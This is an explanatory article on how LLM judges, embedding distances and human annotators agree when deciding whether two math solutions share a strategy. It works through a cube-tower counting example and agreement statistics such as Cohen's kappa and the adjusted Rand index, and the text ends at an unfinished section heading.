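# Do LLM judges, embeddings and human experts agree on whether two solutions use the same strategy?

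## What does "the same strategy" mean, and how is agreement about it measured?

In mathematical problem solving, a strategy is the central idea by which a solution reaches its answer, as distinct from its wording, notation and layout. Many problems can be solved with several strategies. Researchers in mathematics education have long counted how many a student can find for one problem, and researchers now count the strategies of large language models (LLMs) in much the same way. Every such count requires repeated decisions about whether two solutions use the same strategy. This same-strategy verdict can come from human experts, an LLM judge (a language model prompted to make the decision) or a program that compares the two texts numerically, and these sources do not always agree.

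Problem 17 of the 2019 AMC 10A, an American school contest, is a convenient example. A child has 2 red, 3 blue and 4 green cubes and builds towers of 8 cubes, leaving one out. The task is to count the different possible towers.

**Solution A** counts arrangements of all nine cubes. Putting the unused cube on top of a tower of eight gives an arrangement of nine, and removing the top cube gives the tower back, so the two match one to one. Cubes of the same colour are interchangeable, so there are 9!/(2!3!4!) = 362,880/288 = 1,260 towers.

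**Solution B** splits the towers by the colour of the unused cube. If it is red, the tower has 1 red, 3 blue and 4 green cubes, so there are 8!/(1!3!4!) = 280 towers. If it is blue, there are 8!/(2!2!4!) = 420, and if it is green, 8!/(2!3!3!) = 560. The total is 1,260.

In **Solution C**, r, b and g are the numbers of red, blue and green cubes in the tower, with r ≤ 2, b ≤ 3, g ≤ 4 and r + b + g = 8. Then (r, b, g) is (1,3,4), (2,2,4) or (2,3,3), and summing 8!/(r!b!g!) over these triples gives 1,260.

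Art of Problem Solving's *2019 AMC 10A Problems/Problem 17*, a page of solutions shared by contest solvers, lists A under "Clever Bijection" (a bijection is a one-to-one matching) and B under "Casework". The teaching site Random Math also uses casework, but lists the possible sets of used cubes, much as C does. Most mathematicians would say that B and C use the same strategy and that A uses a different one. Yet B and C share almost no phrasing, while A and B both end in a factorial divided by factorials. So that judgment must be based on something other than how the solutions look.

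One reason to count strategies is to assess flexibility. *Strategic flexibility in university mathematics* (2023) opens with 40 Spanish first-year students who had to differentiate log(x²). Thirty-nine used the chain rule, and one first rewrote the expression as 2 log x, which makes the answer immediate. A test that scores only correct answers cannot distinguish that student from the rest. Tests of language models have the same limitation. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, gave 80 contest problems to four leading models, which solved 95% to 100% of them when prompted for one solution. When prompted for several strategies, the models produced between 110 and 184 distinct valid ones, compared with 217 in a collection of human solutions to the same problems.

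The other use is in training. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks each final answer and rewards the model for correct ones. A correct solution gets the same reward whether it uses a new strategy or repeats an old one, and models tend to settle on fewer strategies. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, this way in *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*. Its accuracy on olympiad problems rose from 15% to 28%, while the expected number of distinct strategies among 16 correct solutions (its coverage, or cov@16) fell from 2.30 to 1.79. This loss matters in practice because, as they also found, methods that sample many solutions and choose among them gain more when the samples cover more strategies. Some researchers therefore add a diversity reward for solutions that differ from the model's others, so a person or an automated method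 has to judge which solutions count as different.

### Two working definitions

Lee and colleagues use the word "approach" for strategy. On their definition two correct solutions follow different approaches if they diverge meaningfully in at least one of three respects:

- the mathematical tools, for example algebraic against geometric techniques;
- the structural definitions, meaning how the solver sets the problem up, for example with an auxiliary function or by direct substitution;
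- the representational viewpoint, for example coordinate against synthetic geometry.

Differences in wording, notation, formatting, equation layout and exposition do not count. In the cubes problem, A and B use the same tool, since both count arrangements with repeated colours, but they set the problem up differently. A introduces a ninth position and a matching, while B introduces three cases. Differing in one respect is enough, so A and B are different approaches. C has the same three cases as B under other names, so B and C are the same approach.

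Yang and colleagues use a single criterion and define a strategy as a family of solutions that share a "decisive reasoning move", the step that determines the structural form of the argument. This step can come at the start of a solution or late in it. Solutions that differ only in algebraic manipulation, order of computation or style of explanation belong to the same family. The decisive move in A is to put the ninth cube back, while in B and C it is to sort towers by what is missing. So under both definitions, B and C use the same strategy and A uses a different one.

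Yang and colleagues trace their idea to mathematics education researcher Roza Leikin's work on multiple-solution tasks, in which a student must solve one problem in several ways. Leikin and Lev (2012), in *Mathematical creativity in generally gifted and mathematically excelling adolescents*, treat two solutions as different if they use different representations of a concept, different properties (definitions or theorems) within one field, or properties from different fields. Mahlaba (2020), in *The State of South African Mathematics Education*, quotes a later version of Leikin's list that adds tools from other school subjects. Lee and colleagues' three respects look much like this list, though they may not come from it.

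Leikin's scoring allows for degrees of difference between solutions, which the newer work on language models mostly drops. A student earns 10 points for a first solution and 10 more for each solution from a new group of strategies. A solution from a group already used earns 1 point if it has a clear but minor distinction, and 0.1 if it is almost identical to an earlier one. A student who handed in A, B and C would score 10 + 10 + 0.1 = 20.1, or 21 if the grader thought C's triples were a clear but minor distinction. A same-strategy verdict has no such middle category, so judges must call closely related solutions either the same or different, and two sensible people can easily disagree.

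GPT-5.4, one of the four models that Yang and colleagues tested, gave a closely related solution to the cube problem. It began with all 3⁸ = 6,561 ways to colour eight positions, subtracted the towers with too many cubes of some colour, and added back those it had subtracted twice: 6,561 − 3,489 − 1,697 − 577 + 406 + 56 = 1,260. In Yang and colleagues' data, this is casework, the same strategy as B. According to their notes for the problem, complementary counting by cases is equivalent to B, and a generating function merely encodes the same cases algebraically. That is defensible, but somebody applying Lee and colleagues' second respect could well answer "different", because the solver removes bad towers from a larger collection and never considers which cube is missing. Both answers are consistent with the mathematics, but they differ in granularity, or how finely they divide solutions into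 strategies.

The wording of a definition does not settle where one strategy ends and another begins, either. Under Lee and colleagues' definition, a difference in just one of three respects is enough to make two strategies different, which seems to favour splitting. But they instructed their LLM judge to create a separate group only when the difference is substantial and central, and to merge when in doubt.

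### What form the verdict takes

Lee and colleagues collected human verdicts through pairwise judging, in which each annotator saw a problem with two correct solutions and chose "same approach" or "different approach". This is the simplest thing to ask of a person, but it is laborious because n solutions make n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 120 pairs for 16 solutions and 2,016 for 64. Separate verdicts can also contradict one another, as when a judge says that A and B use the same approach, and that B and C do, but that A and C use different ones.

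In clustering, the judge receives a set of solutions and puts each one in exactly one group. For the cubes, the right clustering is {A}, {B, C}. The resulting judgments about pairs can't contradict one another, and the number of groups is the number of strategies. For these reasons, Lee and colleagues had their LLM judge, GPT-5.2, cluster solutions when they moved from 80 pairs to thousands of solutions.

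Yang and colleagues chose a third form, matching to a list. They first drew up the known strategy families for each problem from the solutions on Art of Problem Solving, 217 families over the 80 problems. Two AI coders then compared each new solution with the list for its problem and labelled it with a family, "novel" or "uncertain". Two solutions share a strategy if they carry the same label. The labels hold only within one problem, since "casework" on the cubes and on a geometry question may have little in common. The list resembles what Leikin and Lev call an expert solution space, the most complete set of solutions known at a given time. A shared list keeps all coders at the same granularity, but its gaps and odd boundaries also affect all their labels. Two coders who faithfully follow the same questionable note will agree perfectly. The four models produced 50 valid strategies that were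 missing from the list.

The last form involves no judge. A model converts each solution into an embedding, a vector of numbers, and a formula measures how far apart two vectors lie. The usual choice is cosine distance,

d(u, v) = 1 − (u · v)/(‖u‖ ‖v‖),

which is 0 for vectors that point the same way and 1 for vectors at right angles. For u = (1, 0) and v = (0.8, 0.6) it is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. A distance is not yet a verdict. Somebody has to choose a threshold below which two solutions count as the same, or else skip verdicts altogether and take the average distance in a set as its diversity. Suppose, with invented numbers, that B and C lie 0.20 apart because their wording differs, and A and B only 0.15 apart because they share phrases about red, blue and green cubes. Then no threshold works. Any value that unites B and C also unites A and B.

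A verdict in any form can wrongly separate solutions that share a strategy, such as B and C (a false split), or wrongly join solutions with different strategies, such as A and B (a false merge). False splits raise the strategy count (three strategies for the cubes instead of two), and false merges lower it. In early trials, Lee and colleagues found that a naively prompted judge tended to make false splits, separating solutions over notation, formatting, an added verification step or an equivalent reformulation. They added the instruction to merge when in doubt to counter this, but it presumably causes some false merges.

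Calling a verdict false requires a standard to compare it with. In practice, researchers use reference labels, which are human verdicts they treat as correct.

### Percent agreement and kappa

Percent agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict. Lee and colleagues had two people label each of 80 pairs of solutions, and their labels matched on 64 pairs, or 80%. This figure is hard to interpret alone because two raters who paid no attention would also agree some of the time by chance.

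Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If p₀ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement that two raters would reach by chance, given how often each of them uses each verdict, then

κ = (p₀ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ).

It equals 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level, and less than 0 for anything worse than chance.

Suppose two raters each call 40 of 80 pairs "same". Both say "same" on 32 pairs, both say "different" on 32, and they disagree on the other 16, so observed agreement is 64/80 = 0.80. By chance, both would say "same" with probability 0.5 × 0.5 and both "different" with probability 0.5 × 0.5, so pₑ = 0.50. Then κ = (0.80 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.60. Lee and colleagues' study is roughly like this, because they deliberately balanced their set, with two same-approach and two different-approach pairs for each of 20 problems. Their 80% agreement therefore corresponds to a kappa of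 about 0.6, provided that the annotators' verdicts split about as evenly as the study's own labels.

With a different mix of labels, the same 80% agreement can be slightly worse than chance. If two raters each call 90 of 100 pairs "same" and 10 "different", and they agree on 80, then both must have said "same" on those 80 pairs. Each must also have said "different" on 10 pairs that the other called "same", so they never agree that two solutions differ. Chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = −0.11.

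| Share of pairs each rater calls "same" | Agreement expected by chance | Kappa when observed agreement is 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.60 |
| 70% | 58% | 0.52 |
| 80% | 68% | 0.38 |
| 90% | 82% | −0.11 |

Sets of pairs are likely to be lopsided unless the test is deliberately balanced. If a model solves the cube problem sixteen times, fifteen times by casework and once by the bijection, then 105 of the 120 pairs are "same", or 87.5%. Easy problems produce even more lopsided sets. When Lee and colleagues searched for problems with at least three distinct, workable approaches, only 9 of the 1,319 problems in GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, passed their filter, compared with 328 of 675 in the much harder OlympiadBench. A low kappa on a lopsided set may only mean that the set has too few "different" pairs to show whether the raters can recognise one, rather than that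 the raters are careless.

Yang and colleagues' reliability figures show the effect in real data. Their two AI coders, GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3.1-flash, agreed on whether the strategy was mathematically valid for 93.9% of 924 outputs, but on which strategy it was for only 85.4%. Kappa was nevertheless lower for validity (0.651) than for strategy (0.805). Given these figures, the kappa formula implies chance agreement of about 83% for validity, where one answer predominated, and about 25% for strategy, where the coders had many labels to choose from.

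The kappa of 0.805 probably overstates the coders' agreement somewhat. It appears to be calculated over all 80 problems together, although the labels mean something only within a problem. On a problem with just two families in regular use, like the cubes, coders would agree by chance far more than 25% of the time. The figure also isn't comparable with a kappa for yes-or-no verdicts on pairs, because the coders were choosing from a list.

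### Precision, recall and the adjusted Rand index

Kappa treats both raters alike. When one side is a set of reference labels, it is often more useful to know which kind of error the judge makes. Pairwise precision is the share of the pairs which the judge called "same" that really are the same. Pairwise recall is the share of the truly same pairs that the judge called "same". False merges lower precision and false splits lower recall. (If a study takes "different" as the verdict it is looking for, the two swap roles, so it pays to check.)

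Suppose the cube problem has two more solutions: A′, a second bijection, and B′, a second piece of casework. The reference clustering is {A, A′}, {B, B′, C}. Five solutions make ten pairs, and four of these use the same strategy: A with A′, and the three pairs within B, B′ and C. If a judge is misled by C's notation and returns {A, A′}, {B, B′}, {C}, it marks two pairs as "same", both correctly, so precision is 2/2 = 1. It finds two of the four same-strategy pairs, so recall is 2/4 = 0.5. It agrees with the reference on eight of the ten pairs, so percent agreement is 80%.

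The adjusted Rand index condenses the comparison of two clusterings into one number and, like kappa, subtracts what chance would give. Let S be the number of pairs that both clusterings put together, R the number that the reference puts together, J the number that the judge puts together, and T the total number of pairs. Then

ARI = (S − RJ/T)/((R + J)/2 − RJ/T).

Here S = 2, R = 4, J = 2 and T = 10. The chance term RJ/T is 0.8, and the index is (2 − 0.8)/(3 − 0.8) = 0.55. The index is 1 for identical clusterings and about 0 for random ones. For two clusterings of the same solutions, it is algebraically equal to Cohen's kappa computed over the pairs.

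The table sets this judge beside one that puts everything in a single group, and another that moves C in with the bijections.

| Judge's clustering | Strategies counted | Percent agreement | Precision | Recall | ARI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {A, A′}, {B, B′}, {C} | 3 | 80% | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| {A, A′, B, B′, C} | 1 | 40% | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| {A, A′, C}, {B, B′} | 2 | 60% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.17 |

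Putting every solution in a single group gives perfect recall but distinguishes nothing, so its index is 0. The last row shows that the number of strategies can be correct even when the grouping is wrong. The judge finds two strategies, which is the right number, but it falsely merges C with A and A′ and falsely splits it from B and B′, and the two errors cancel in the count.

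## How often do human experts agree with one another?

The most direct evidence comes from the study by Lee and colleagues, where annotators reached 80% agreement on whether two solutions use the same strategy, the judgment needed to count strategies. Other researchers have asked human coders related questions, such as which strategies a set of solutions contains or which rule of thumb a solver relied on. Kappas in those studies range from 0.37 to 0.87, and much of that variation comes from differences in what the coders had to read and decide.

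Lee and colleagues chose their 20 problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems sorted by topic, using their filter for problems with several workable approaches. Three language models each wrote 32 solutions to every candidate problem, and the researchers threw out any solution with a wrong answer or a faulty step. They sorted the rest by approach themselves and kept a problem only if a single model's solutions included the four pairs needed for a balanced set.

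Seventeen graduate students, all unpaid volunteers, shared the labelling, and a typical annotator handled nine or ten pairs. All had at least a bachelor's degree in an engineering-related field. They were numerate but did not necessarily compare solutions professionally, so "expert" slightly overstates their qualifications. They worked from the three-part definition without seeing how the researchers had sorted the solutions, and the instructions had no worked examples or "unsure" option.

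With only 80 pairs, the 80% figure has a margin of error of about nine percentage points, so the kappa of about 0.6 could be anything from 0.4 to 0.8. Screening also excluded problems whose solutions blurred into one another so much that the researchers could not form the four pairs. An unscreened sample would probably contain more borderline pairs, though also more pairs that are obviously the same.

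### Algebra against geometry and counting

The annotators agreed on 91% of pairs in Intermediate Algebra but only 67% in Geometry and 67% in Counting and Probability. With 80 pairs in total and four per problem, the only counts that fit these percentages are 40 of 44 pairs in Intermediate Algebra and 24 of 36 in the other two topics combined. One of those two topics must have supplied only three problems.

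If the annotators' labels were split evenly between "same" and "different" within each topic, kappa would be about 0.82 for algebra and 0.33 for geometry and counting. If they instead labeled 70% of the geometry and counting pairs "same", kappa for those pairs would be about 0.21.

If the 80 pairs were unrelated, a gap this wide would occur by chance about one time in a hundred. But the pairs came four to a problem, so one awkward geometry problem could have produced several disputes. The topic probably matters, but the size of its effect is uncertain.

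One possible reason is that solvers usually write out the main tool in an algebraic solution, such as a discriminant. Solutions to counting problems often differ in how the solver set up the count, which the reader has to infer from a string of factorials. Another possible reason is that engineers use algebra every day but seldom write geometry proofs. Lee and colleagues do not choose between such explanations, and suggest that future work compare annotators with different mathematical backgrounds.

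### Agreeing on a list of strategies

Yang and colleagues report much higher agreement, 93.3% with a kappa of 0.865, but their coders were doing a different task, drawing up the lists of strategy families from the Art of Problem Solving solutions. Two pairs of coders did this independently for 30 of the 80 problems, with one pair covering 14 and the other 16.

The coders named the strategies themselves, so the researchers could not compare the labels directly. They lined up the labels from each pair of coders in temporary slots, six per problem, and recorded whether each coder had marked each slot present or absent. Coders A and B agreed on 75 of 84 slots (89.3%, kappa 0.786), and C and D agreed on 93 of 96 (96.9%, kappa 0.934).

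Many of these agreements concern slots that neither coder used, because the finished lists average only 2.7 families per problem and leave about three of the six slots empty. The published agreement of 93.3% and kappa of 0.865 imply chance agreement of about 51%, which fits each coder marking about 80 of the 180 slots. They disagreed on 12 slots, so both marked about 74 and neither marked about 94. By this rough estimate, agreement was still high on the slots that at least one coder used, at about 86% (74 of 86).

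The matching of the two coders' labels is harder to correct for. Suppose one coder writes "symmetry" and the other writes "equal pieces". If the researchers decide that these mean the same thing, both coders fill one slot and leave another empty, which counts as two agreements. If the researchers decide otherwise, each label takes its own slot, which counts as two disagreements. The researchers therefore had to judge for themselves whether strategies were the same, and they did so while looking at both coders' labels. If five of the roughly 74 matches paired labels that meant different things, the kappa would drop from 0.865 to about 0.75.

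The slots also record only whether a coder found a strategy somewhere among the solutions, not which solutions the coder filed under it. For the five solutions to the cubes problem, one coder might file C under casework and another might file it under the bijections. Both would mark "bijection" and "casework" as present and leave four slots empty, so they would score 100%. But they would agree on whether two solutions use the same strategy for only six of the ten pairs. Real coders may rarely misfile a solution this way, but you couldn't tell from the kappa of 0.865 if they did. That kappa measures agreement about which strategies exist for a problem, so it can't be compared with the 0.6 from Lee and colleagues to judge which group was more careful.

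### Solutions that leave the strategy unclear

The contest solutions were also easy for the coders to read, because people who post on Art of Problem Solving write for other solvers and sometimes name the strategy in the title, as with "Clever Bijection". Students' spoken explanations of their work are much less helpful to coders.

Asano, Litman and Walker (2025), in *Can LLMs simulate the same correct solutions to free-response math problems*, used 39 recorded dialogues in which undergraduates, alone or in pairs, taught ratio problems to a conversational robot. The dialogues contained 404 solutions. While annotating, one of the researchers wrote a list of possible formulas for each problem, then trained other annotators to use it, so that every problem or step had two independent sets of labels. The average kappa between the two sets was 0.491.

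In one problem, the robot, Emma, wants to cover her body with waterproof paint. Her legs have 6 square inches of surface and take 2 fluid ounces, and 1 fluid ounce covers 3 square inches of her arms. Students must find the area of her body, which takes 3 fluid ounces. The answer is 9 square inches. The list for this step has five ways to reach it, including tripling the ratio 1:3, working from the ratio 6:2, and solving the equation area/paint = 3. One pair of students told Emma to use "the same ratio" as in the previous step and to multiply the paint by it. Asano and colleagues coded this as tripling 1:3. But the amount of paint and the ratio are both three, so "times three", which one of the students also said, fits the equation just as well. The students may not have had a particular formula in mind, in which case training annotators could not resolve the ambiguity.

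The kappa may make this agreement look worse than it was. After disputes on this step were settled, 78% of the students' solutions fell under the first route, 16% under the second and 5% under the third. Two coders who used the labels at those rates would agree by chance 64% of the time. If the actual coders' kappa for this step was the average of 0.491, they agreed on about 82% of the solutions, roughly as often as the annotators in the study by Lee and colleagues.

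Asano and colleagues also collected 5,838 solutions from language models and had only one person code them, reasoning that these solutions were clearer than the students' speech. They probably were, but the annotators who agreed on only 67% of the geometry and counting pairs were also reading model-written solutions, so clear writing does not guarantee agreement about the strategy.

The lowest figure for expert agreement comes from outside school mathematics. A Boolean satisfiability problem asks whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes a logical formula true. One way to solve a hard formula is to pick a variable and solve two simpler formulas, one with the variable true and one with it false. In *Learning How to Cube*, Erata, Kouteili and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to pick the variable and explain its choice, usually in one to three sentences.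 Two experts then read the same 50 explanations and named the main heuristic in each from a fixed list. Their kappa was 0.37. Given how often each expert used each label, they would have agreed on about 21% of the explanations by chance, so this kappa implies that they named the same heuristic for only about half of them.

Erata and colleagues attribute this to explanations that mention several heuristics at once. When an LLM labelled every heuristic it could find in 388 explanations, it found an average of 2.2 per explanation. One explanation gives three reasons for recommending a variable: it appears in 20 clauses, it appears in both positive and negative form, and fixing it would split the formula evenly. Any of these could be the main reason. The LLM was instructed to choose the reason that comes first in such cases, which would make labels more consistent but the choice no less arbitrary.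 Coders can face the same difficulty with a long mathematical solution that sets up coordinates, exploits a symmetry and finishes with an inequality, because they must decide which step was decisive.

| Study | Material | What the coders decided | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, all topics | Model-written solutions | Same or different approach | 80% | about 0.60 |
| Lee and colleagues, algebra | Model-written solutions | Same or different approach | 91% | about 0.82 |
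| Lee and colleagues, geometry and counting | Model-written solutions | Same or different approach | 67% | about 0.33 |
| Yang and colleagues | Contest solvers' written solutions | Which strategies occur for a problem | 93% (about 86% without empty slots) | 0.865 |
| Asano and colleagues | Students' spoken explanations | Which formula from a list | – | 0.491 |
| Erata and colleagues | A model's short explanations | Main heuristic from a list | about 50% | 0.37 |

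Nobody varied one of these conditions while holding the rest fixed, so any explanation of the spread in agreement is partly guesswork. Still, training does not seem to be the main factor, and clear material probably matters more. Asano and colleagues trained their annotators and got a kappa of 0.491, while the graduate students who compared pairs reached about 0.6 with only a page of instructions.

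Agreement also depends on who wrote the categories. The coders of the contest problems defined their own strategy families after reading the solutions, so they could draw the boundaries where the solutions separated most naturally. The annotators in the other mathematical studies had to use categories that someone else had defined. People who develop a scheme together also come to share unwritten assumptions, so outsiders working only from its text might agree less.

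### Careless errors and real ambiguity

Two annotators may disagree because one of them made a mistake, such as overlooking an auxiliary function, and would change her verdict if somebody pointed it out. They may also disagree because the definition allows both answers, and then discussion won't settle the matter. With only two labels per pair, we can't tell how many of the 16 disagreements in the study by Lee and colleagues were of each kind. Two extreme cases show how much this matters.

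Suppose first that every pair has a correct verdict and that each disagreement came from one annotator's mistake. If each annotator is right with probability q, independently of the other, they agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². Setting this equal to 0.8 gives q ≈ 0.89. Both would be wrong on only about one pair in 80, so almost all of the 64 verdicts they agreed on would be correct.

Suppose instead that nobody made a mistake, but each annotator in effect chose at random on ambiguous pairs. The two annotators would then disagree on half of those pairs, so 16 disputes imply 32 ambiguous pairs. They would have agreed by chance on the other 16, making a quarter of the 64 agreed verdicts arbitrary, and the data would not show which ones.

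The truth is presumably somewhere in between. The difference between topics suggests that inattention was not the main problem, since annotators have no obvious reason to be so much more careless about geometry than about algebra. If inattention caused at most 9 points of disagreement, the level found in algebra, then at least about 24 of the 33 points in the other topics came from something else. The cause could be ambiguity or annotators not understanding the mathematics well enough. Using specialists would help only with the second.

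More labels per pair would help to distinguish annotator mistakes from cases the definition doesn't clearly cover. If eight of nine annotators say "same", the ninth probably made a mistake, whereas a five-to-four split suggests that the definition is unclear for that pair. Asking annotators for a one-sentence reason would be cheaper, and would at least show whether they noticed the same features of the solutions.

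Some ambiguity survives even careful review. Yang and colleagues discuss a regular hexagon ABCDEF with side 1, in which X, Y and Z are the midpoints of AB, CD and EF. The task is to find the area that the triangles ACE and XYZ have in common. GPT-5.4 offered two solutions:

- The first takes triangle XYZ and subtracts three equal corners: 9√3/16 − 3(√3/32) = 15√3/32.
- The second cuts the common region into a central triangle and three equal side triangles, and adds them up: 3√3/16 + 3(3√3/32) = 15√3/32.

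In the final coding, the first solution belongs to a family of strategies that decompose the figure and compute areas, and the second belongs to a family of geometric transformations. Strategies in the second family typically turn the figure into a simpler one with an affine map, such as a stretch or shear, which preserves ratios of areas. Yang and colleagues present the pair as an example of similar computations with different dominant steps. But the second solution uses similar triangles and contains no such map, and the description of the first family includes the same kind of cut, into a central triangle and three others. A careful coder could therefore call the two solutions the same strategy.

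### What happens to the disputed items

Researchers need one reference label per item, so someone has to resolve the coders' disagreements. Yang and colleagues had their coders discuss them, then used the resulting scheme for the remaining 50 problems. In Asano and colleagues' study, the researcher who had written the scheme resolved every disagreement, though he did not automatically side with his own earlier label. Lee and colleagues resolved their 16 disputed pairs themselves.

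Having the researchers settle disagreements is a reasonable way to get consistent labels, since the people who wrote a definition know best what they meant by it. But it makes the reference labels less independent than the term "human judgment" suggests. The researchers chose the label for 16 of the 80 pairs after two annotators disagreed, including 12 of the 36 pairs in geometry and counting. They had also sorted the same solutions by approach before the annotators saw them, so they already had a view of the disputed pairs. When an LLM judge agrees with the reference labels on these pairs, it is agreeing with the researchers' reading of the definition, which other mathematicians may not share.

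Settling the disputes also changes the human benchmark. The 80% figure is how often two annotators match each other, not how often one would match the final labels. If all the disputes were slips and the researchers resolved them correctly, a new annotator of the same ability would match about 88% of the final labels. If they all came from ambiguous pairs, the new annotator would match only about 80%, because they would disagree with the final label on half of the 32 coin tosses. A judge that matches 85% of the final labels could be slightly worse or slightly better than a typical annotator, depending on how many of the disputes had a right answer.

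## How closely do LLM judges match human experts?

In the study by Lee and colleagues, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 5 each matched 85% of the final labels, while two human annotators matched each other on 80% of the pairs. At face value, both models are about as good as a second person, but they make different errors. Few other LLM judges of strategy have been compared with people this carefully in published work.

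### How the judges work

In the simplest design, the judge gives a yes-or-no answer on whether two solutions use the same method. *Distributional Clarity* (Sun, Cai and colleagues, 2026) used this design in studying why some models gain more from reinforcement learning than others. A program takes the correct solutions to a problem one at a time and has the judge compare each with the first member of every existing group. The solution joins the first group that the judge says matches, or starts a new group if none does. Sorting 16 solutions into two groups this way takes at most 29 comparisons, instead of the 120 needed to compare every pair, but the judge never compares most pairs directly.

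Sun and colleagues' prompt tells the judge to count two methods as the same if they use the same key theorems, formulas or logical strategy, and to ignore variable names, order of calculation and verbosity. Its examples of different methods include geometry versus algebra, and brute-force enumeration versus a combinatorial formula. A judge that applied the prompt literally would merge solutions A and B of the cubes problem, since both rely on the formula for arrangements with repeated colours. A judge that gave more weight to "logical strategy" would separate them. Sun and colleagues report no comparison with human verdicts, so it is unclear whether their judge tends to merge or separate such solutions.

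They did inspect some of the judge's output. Llama and a model derived from it seemed to use more distinct methods than Qwen, but they had often reached the right answer through made-up steps, which the judge had counted as new methods.

Lee and colleagues have their judge cluster full solutions instead. It reads up to eight at once and returns a list of groups, each with a name, a one- or two-sentence core idea and the numbers of its members. For larger sets, the program works in two rounds:

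1. It splits the solutions into chunks of at most eight, and the judge clusters each chunk separately.
2. It takes one representative from every group, and the judge clusters the representatives. Every other solution follows its representative.

Clustering 64 solutions takes only nine calls to the judge, and doing this for 150 problems costs about $7. But the second round can't separate two solutions that the judge wrongly merged in the first.

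Under the prompt, the judge should merge when in doubt and should usually group two solutions together if a single sentence explains why both work. Before finishing, the judge must also check whether each pair of groups differs in core mechanism or only in execution. Lee and colleagues developed this wording on separate solutions and kept the 80 human-labelled pairs for the final test, so they did not tune the prompt to those labels.

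Other judges read a summary instead of a full solution. When Lee and colleagues searched for problems with several workable approaches, GPT-5.2 wrote up to four plans per problem, each with a title, a core idea and three to eight steps. The same model, with another prompt, then counted how many were distinct. In the study by Yang and colleagues, the tested models summarised their own solutions, giving each a strategy name, a short description and key steps. Summaries remove much of the variation in wording, but the judge then depends on the model that wrote them, which might give routine casework an impressive name or leave out the most important step.

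Yang and colleagues gave their two AI coders these summaries, along with the problem, its list of known strategies and four worked examples. The AI coders disagreed about the strategy, its validity or the correctness of the answer on 184 of the 924 outputs, and human coders settled those cases. People also checked a sample of the labels on which the AI coders agreed, which is the more informative test.

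Researchers also use strategy diversity to argue for new training methods. Huang, Panaganti and colleagues (2026), in *FlowBalance*, report a diversity of 0.22 among correct solutions after training with their method, compared with 0.10 after a standard one. Their measure, Simpson diversity, is usually defined as the chance that two randomly chosen solutions belong to different groups. In one convincing example, one model fits a figure into a 4 × 5 × 8 box, while the other uses the Cayley–Menger determinant, a formula for volume in terms of edge lengths. Still, Huang and colleagues call the result a "one-seed LLM-judged diagnostic". Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure*, also report that their training method makes successful strategies more diverse.

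Claims like these are only as reliable as the judgments of whether two solutions use the same strategy. Lee and colleagues point to three earlier evaluations that used LLMs to judge diversity in mathematics without defining it or checking the LLM's judgments against those of people.

### Equal scores, different errors

Each judge scored 85%, matching 68 of the 80 reference labels. The two annotators had agreed on 64 of the pairs, and the researchers resolved the other 16. GPT-5.2 matched 62 of the undisputed labels but only 6 of the disputed ones, while Claude matched 57 undisputed labels and 11 disputed ones.

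| Judge | Matches on 64 undisputed pairs | Matches on 16 disputed pairs | Agreement with final labels | Average agreement with one annotator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 62 | 6 | 85% | 87.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57 | 11 | 85% | 81% |
| A second annotator | – | – | – | 80% |

The last column gives a fairer comparison than 85% against 80%, because it leaves out the researchers' resolution. On a disputed pair, one annotator answered "same" and the other "different", so any verdict matches exactly one of them and counts as half a match. The 16 disputed pairs therefore add 8 matches to each judge's score. GPT-5.2 scores (62 + 8)/80 = 87.5% and Claude scores (57 + 8)/80 = 81%. The highest possible score is (64 + 8)/80 = 90%.

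By this measure, Claude is about as good as a second annotator and GPT-5.2 is somewhat better. But the difference between the two judges comes from only five pairs, so it could easily be due to chance.

The results on the disputed pairs are more troubling, because they give no good evidence that either judge can reproduce the researchers' reading of the definition where people disagree about it. Tossing a coin would match the researchers on 8 of the 16 pairs on average. It would do at least as badly as GPT-5.2 about 23% of the time, and at least as well as Claude about 11% of the time.

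On each of the ten pairs where GPT-5.2 and the researchers disagreed, one of the two human annotators had given the same verdict as GPT-5.2, so the disagreements are not necessarily mathematical mistakes. The instructions may partly explain them, since GPT-5.2 had to call two solutions the same when in doubt and the annotators had no such rule. If so, most of the ten should be pairs that GPT-5.2 called "same" and the researchers called "different", but the published totals do not include the direction of the disagreements. Too little reasoning seems a less likely cause, because Lee and colleagues ran GPT-5.2 without extended reasoning after seeing little gain from it.

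The two judges have equal scores but sometimes disagree with each other. Each contradicts the final labels on 12 pairs. If these are 24 different pairs, the judges agree on 56 of 80, or 70%. If the errors overlap as much as the totals allow, they agree on 70 pairs, or 88%. Replacing one judge with the other might therefore change 10 to 24 of the 80 verdicts without changing the published accuracy.

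Lee and colleagues removed solutions with faulty steps from the test by hand, but their large-scale counts include any solution with a correct final answer. In one of their published examples, two of the six solutions for the length of an angle bisector in a triangle with sides 9, 12 and 15 put the right angle at the wrong corner. The mistake is harmless there because neither solution uses that angle. But the invented steps that inflated the count for Sun and colleagues suggest that flawed reasoning can also mislead a judge, and the 85% figure does not measure that risk. It also covers only pairs, whereas the counts depend on how the judge sorts dozens of solutions.

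A separate test compared the judge of distinct plans with human labels on 50 problems. Over five runs, GPT-5.2's precision was 0.964 and its recall was 0.871. The positive class appears to be "distinct". If so, GPT-5.2 mostly erred by treating different plans as the same, missing about four real distinctions for every false one it reported.

This imbalance is surprising because the prompt for plans tells the judge not to merge plans merely because they belong to the same field, and says that two plans can differ even when they compute the same quantity. However, another rule requires the judge to treat all plans as one approach when a single standard method dominates the problem, which may account for some of the missed distinctions. Missing a few distinctions is acceptable when choosing problems, because the researchers lose some suitable problems but admit few unsuitable ones. A judge with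 the same tendency would be less suited to counting every strategy a model uses.

### When two models share an error

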